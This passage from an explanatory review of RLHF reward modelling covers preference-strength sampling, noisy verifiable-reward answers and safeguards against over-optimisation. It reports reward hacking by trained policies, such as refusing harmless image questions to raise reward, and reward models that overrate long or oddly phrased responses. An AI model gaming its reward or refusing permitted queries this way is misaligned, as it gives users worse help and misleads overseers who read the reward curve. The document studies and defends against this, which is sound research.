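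Chittepu and colleagues built their comparisons from UltraFeedback in two ways. Equal sampling uses each preference about equally often as the stronger one. Random sampling draws two preferences at random and trains on whichever is stronger. By simple probability, random sampling takes about 19% of its training examples from the strongest tenth of preferences and about 1% from the weakest tenth, before the researchers discard comparisons that are too close. Weak preferences therefore have much more influence under equal sampling.

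The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B. UltraRM, a reward model from the UltraFeedback project, judged the win rates.

| Training | Accuracy on test pairs | Win rate against ordinary DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2 | – | 11.7 |
| Margins from the dataset's scores | 71.9 | 61.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO-PoP, equal sampling | 80.0 | 57.8 | 12.3 |
| DPO-PoP, random sampling | 71.1 | 62.4 | 14.2 |

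The reward model trained with equal sampling was almost 9 percentage points more accurate on the test pairs than the one trained with random sampling, but its policy wrote worse responses. With an 8-billion-parameter model, equal sampling again gave higher accuracy (82% against 71%) but a lower win rate (56% against 63%). Equal sampling improved accuracy on weak preferences but reduced it on strong ones. This fits the earlier argument about regret, since an error on a pair with a true gap of 2 adds twenty times as much regret as an error on a pair with a gap of 0.1. Chittepu and colleagues also suspect that the reward model trained with equal sampling fitted noise in the weak preferences.

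The trade-off is between two ways of choosing the comparisons. Both policies, including the one with better accuracy on weak preferences, beat ordinary DPO, which ignores preference strength.

Training length complicates the comparison with the baselines. DPO-PoP had two comparisons for every original preference, so it trained on twice as many examples. Chittepu and colleagues varied this number in a smaller experiment with 7,500 preferences.

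| Comparisons per preference | Equal sampling, accuracy | Equal sampling, win rate | Random sampling, accuracy | Random sampling, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 55 | 67 | 57 |
| 2 | 67 | 68 | 66 | 71 |
| 4 | 65 | 77 | 66 | 77 |
| 8 | 64 | 75 | 65 | 77 |
| 16 | 63 | 69 | 66 | 72 |

With one comparison per preference, DPO-PoP trained on as many examples as the baselines, and its win rates with both sampling methods were below the 60% achieved using margins from the dataset's scores. Much of its advantage may therefore come from longer training. With four comparisons, the two sampling methods had the same win rate and almost the same accuracy, so the trade-off between them disappeared. However, going from one comparison to four lowered the accuracy of equal sampling by 2 points and raised its win rate by 22 points, so accuracy and response quality still changed in opposite directions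 during training.

Chittepu and colleagues also prove a bound on classification error for linear reward models. One of its terms grows with the square root of the sum of 1/m², where m is the required margin for each pair. One pair with a margin of 0.1 adds as much to that sum as 400 pairs with a margin of 2. The term suggests that weak preferences make high accuracy harder to guarantee, but equal sampling, which emphasises them, had the highest accuracy in the main experiment. The bound may be too loose to predict the results.

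Of the policy experiments described here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of close pairs, because both sampling methods draw on the same preferences and differ in how much they use the weak ones. But it uses DPO without a separate reward model, and it defines weak preferences by AI judges' scores rather than human labels of preference strength. In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini compared preferences drawn from 5,000 pairs. Random sampling won 65% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, although both methods had 63% accuracy on test pairs.

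The researchers also reversed some of the strength labels at random. Win rates fell, while the accuracy of equal sampling rose slightly. Reversing a strength label makes the method apply a wider margin to the wrong pair, but it doesn't change which response is labeled as better. The test therefore provides little evidence about mis-ranked pairs.

### Reward-model accuracy and policy quality

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) tests whether a more accurate reward model produces a better policy. Its experiments used QA-FEEDBACK, a dataset of long answers judged separately for relevance, factuality and completeness. Policies trained with moderately accurate reward models did better than those trained with the most accurate ones. The study varied overall accuracy, so it cannot show whether errors on close pairs were responsible. Razin and colleagues' work on reward variance offers another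 explanation, since even an accurate reward model trains a policy slowly if it scores responses too similarly.

Wrong test labels can also make accuracy misleading. In the 2024 PPO study, the baseline and margin-only reward models had the highest accuracy on the original validation labels, peaking after about 4,500 training steps. Their accuracy fluctuated sharply on GPT-4's labels, and on the pairs where those matched the original labels, while the denoised models' accuracy stayed stable. A developer who chose a model by its accuracy on the original labels would have picked one of the two that made PPO unstable. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues split the validation set into 20 groups by preference strength, the reward models differed mainly on ambiguous pairs and pairs with suspect labels, where the test labels are least reliable.

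Duan and colleagues used their bias-resistant reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B with PPO on 20,000 prompts. They compared the trained policy with the original Llama on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy on 50% of prompts and the original on 22%, and called the rest ties. This shows that the training helped, but not that the reward model's resistance to bias did, because the comparison includes no policy trained with an ordinary reward model.

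Two experts also judged 50 of the Arena-Hard pairs without knowing which model wrote which response. Both preferred the trained policy in about half of the pairs. The first expert preferred the original in 42% and called 6% ties, while the second preferred the original in only 20% and called 30% ties, so much of their disagreement probably concerned responses of similar quality. The first expert's count of 26 wins and 21 losses for the trained policy could easily be chance.

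Duan and colleagues' best-of-n test compared their reward model with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. As n increased, the responses selected using the Bradley–Terry model began to score worse on a simulated true reward, while those selected using their model continued to score well. The two models differ in their whole output layer, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of close or mislabelled pairs.

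### Ambiguous queries in a multimodal model

"Ambiguous" can also describe a prompt rather than a pair of responses. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained vision-language models to answer harmless questions about an image and refuse dangerous ones. An AI model sorted the queries by risk. The clean data contained only no-risk and high-risk queries, and the ambiguous version added low-risk and medium-risk ones.

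One study trained Qwen3-VL models with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.04. The reward came from one of three hand-written rules. R1 scored whether the model answered or refused. R2 also counted words shared with a reference answer. R3 added a bonus for mentioning things in the image and a penalty for words found neither in the reference answer nor in a list of the image's contents. A much larger model then judged how often the policy increased its reward at the expense of the task, for instance by refusing a harmless question.

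| Model and reward | Hacking rate, clean data | Hacking rate, ambiguous data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, R1 | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 2 billion parameters, R2 | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| 2 billion parameters, R3 | 27.7% | 36.7% |
| 4 billion parameters, R1 | 33.2% | 39.3% |
| 4 billion parameters, R2 | 16.6% | 19.9% |
| 32 billion parameters, R2 | 11.9% | 15.8% |

Under R1, hacking increased partly because of the rule itself. On an ambiguous query, R1 gives 2 points for refusing and 0.5 for answering, so refusing more often raises the policy's reward on these queries. R2 and R3 give slightly more for answering, but hacking still rose under both.

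The ambiguous condition seems to have changed the test questions as well as the training data. The clean test set had 320 questions, while the ambiguous one had 512, of which 182 were ambiguous. If the R3 policy kept its 27.7% hacking rate on the clear questions, a rate of about 53% on the ambiguous ones would produce the overall 36.7%. The rise could therefore come from harder test questions, even if the ambiguous training data did not change how the policy behaves on clear ones. Testing both policies on both test sets would separate the two effects.

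The boundary in this experiment lies between queries a model should answer and queries it should refuse, whereas a reward model's decision boundary lies between two responses to one prompt. A useful answer and a blunt refusal to an ambiguous query may differ greatly in quality, and two answers to a clear question may be equally good. The experiment also has no learned reward model or human preference labels. It supports the narrower conclusion that a crude reward rule does worse where the right behaviour depends on details the rule does not check.

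### Wrong answers in automatic checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a check against a stored answer or a set of tests. The stored answer can be wrong, but earlier studies reported that this did little harm, even when every stored answer was supposedly incorrect. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that at least 16% of the "incorrect" answers in one widely used test of this claim were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker did not match the same answer written in a different format.

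In one experiment, researchers removed correct answers from the set of wrong ones, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mixtures of right and wrong answers. Average accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers grew, dropping 1.5 points when 10% were wrong and 9.8 points when all were wrong. Training on wrong answers alone did no better than rewarding the policy only for putting its answer in the required format.

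The effect is larger than the experiments with random noise in reward models might suggest, in part because of how the errors are structured. If each response's reward flipped independently, the mistakes would partly cancel within a group of 16. But a wrong stored answer affects the scoring of all 16 responses, and does so again on every later pass through the data, so after three passes it has affected 48 scores. Whenever one response is correct and another matches the wrong stored answer, the reward ranks the clearly worse response higher.

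The wrong answers also came from the base model, so the policy already tended to produce them. Its average reward was 149% higher on the wrong answers than on the right ones, and its outputs became less varied. A developer watching only the reward curve would have seen rapid progress. This resembles a preference dataset in which the labels share the policy's mistakes. Using random integers as stored answers did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. A policy rarely matches a random integer, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a single match among 16 responses gets an advantage of 3.75. This may explain part of the drop.

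Zhu and Kang then tested five modifications of GRPO with half the stored answers wrong. None consistently improved on plain GRPO, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on correct data. One, PGFC, corrects the reward for a known error rate, and the researchers gave it the true rate. Such corrections assume that errors are independent of the question, which is not the case here.

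Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset in which a model turns a question into a database query, and corrected 372 of the stored queries by hand. Across five base models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original set gave accuracies 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected set. These experiments show that an optimiser can fail to average out errors that repeat. They varied the total amount of error and did not directly test preference pairs near a decision boundary.

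### Safeguards during policy training

Developers can also keep an imperfect reward model and limit how strongly the policy follows it. One common approach trains several reward models and lowers a response's score when they disagree:

penalised score = mean score − λ × standard deviation of the scores.

A stricter version uses the lowest of the models' scores. The table shows both versions applied to invented scores from four reward models, with λ = 1. Response A is good, two models overrate B because of an odd phrase, and all four overrate C because it is long.

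| Response | Scores | Mean | Penalised score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| B | 1.0, 1.4, 3.2, 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| C | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Both rules correctly move B below A, but C still comes first because the models give it similar scores. A reward model's scores have no fixed zero, so developers should also subtract each model's score for a reference response before comparing the models. Otherwise, part of the apparent disagreement comes from arbitrary offsets between the models' scores.

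*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that these rules reduced over-optimisation with PPO, even when 25% of the training labels were noisy. Adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance. The study measured performance with a simulated true reward, and random label noise is the kind an ensemble should handle best. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning seed. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because the members shared some errors.

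Averaging the scores of several reward models adds little accuracy by itself. In Duan and colleagues' comparisons, an ensemble of Bradley–Terry models beat a single model by 0.3 to 1.1 points on held-out pairs, and its effect on the RewardBench average ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.1. This suggests that random variation between training runs caused only a small part of the models' errors. These comparisons don't measure the effect of a disagreement penalty, which can still help when the policy finds unusual responses absent from the test pairs.

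Another safeguard shrinks an update when the scores in a group differ by little more than the noise. If developers know the noise variance, they can multiply the group's advantages by

1 − noise variance / observed variance,

and skip the group if the result is zero or less. With a noise variance of 0.25, a group with an observed variance of 1.25 keeps 80% of its update, while a group with a variance of 0.30 keeps 17%. This counters GRPO's tendency to enlarge near ties. STAR-GRPO applies a related idea with a different estimate of reliability. The rule depends on the noise estimate, which repeated training runs can supply, but it cannot detect a shared bias that separates the scores widely.

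Two of Zhu and Kang's five methods, TIS and DAPO, use the simplest form of skipping, which is to discard any group whose responses all receive the same reward. This did not restore the lost accuracy when half the stored answers were wrong. The harmful groups were kept because some of their responses matched the wrong answer and others did not, so their rewards differed.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also be a safeguard, because it limits the influence of one extreme score. Yao and colleagues tested the effect of extreme scores with a reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for most other responses. If one of eight responses contains the phrase and the others score −1, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.47. RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others and does not divide, gives it 6. Across models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the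 hacking rate was 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO. This limit can't fully explain the results, because DAPO normally divides the same way as GRPO, but its hacking rate was 67.2% for the smallest model and 45.5% for the largest.

As the policy changes, the reward model may stop separating its responses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues propose a method called MetaRM that adapts the reward model without new human labels:

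1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Temporarily change the reward model's parameters in the direction that widens the differences between those responses' scores.
3. Calculate the ordinary loss on the original preference pairs with the changed parameters.
4. Use the gradient of that loss to update the original parameters.

The reward model therefore learns more from the old pairs whose labels also help to separate the new responses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report that policies kept improving over three to four rounds of this training on dialogue and summarisation. But no one has judged the new responses. If the reward model gives the worse of two responses a slightly higher score, step 2 widens the gap, and only the old labels can correct the error.

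Fresh human labels on the policy's own responses supply that missing judgement. In Razin and colleagues' simulation, training on pairs of the policy's own responses made a reward model more accurate on such pairs. Fresh labels can also show when the reward model is becoming less reliable. If its agreement with annotators on the policy's own responses falls from 70% to 60%, labelling a sample of 400 pairs at each stage will usually reveal the drop, because each estimate has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

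Developers can apply some of these checks to responses whose scores have risen. Yao and colleagues compared the overall hacking rate with the rate among responses that scored higher than the starting model's response to the same prompt. If the reward tracked quality, the second rate would be lower. In several of their settings it was higher, so responses that appeared to have improved were more likely than average to involve hacking.
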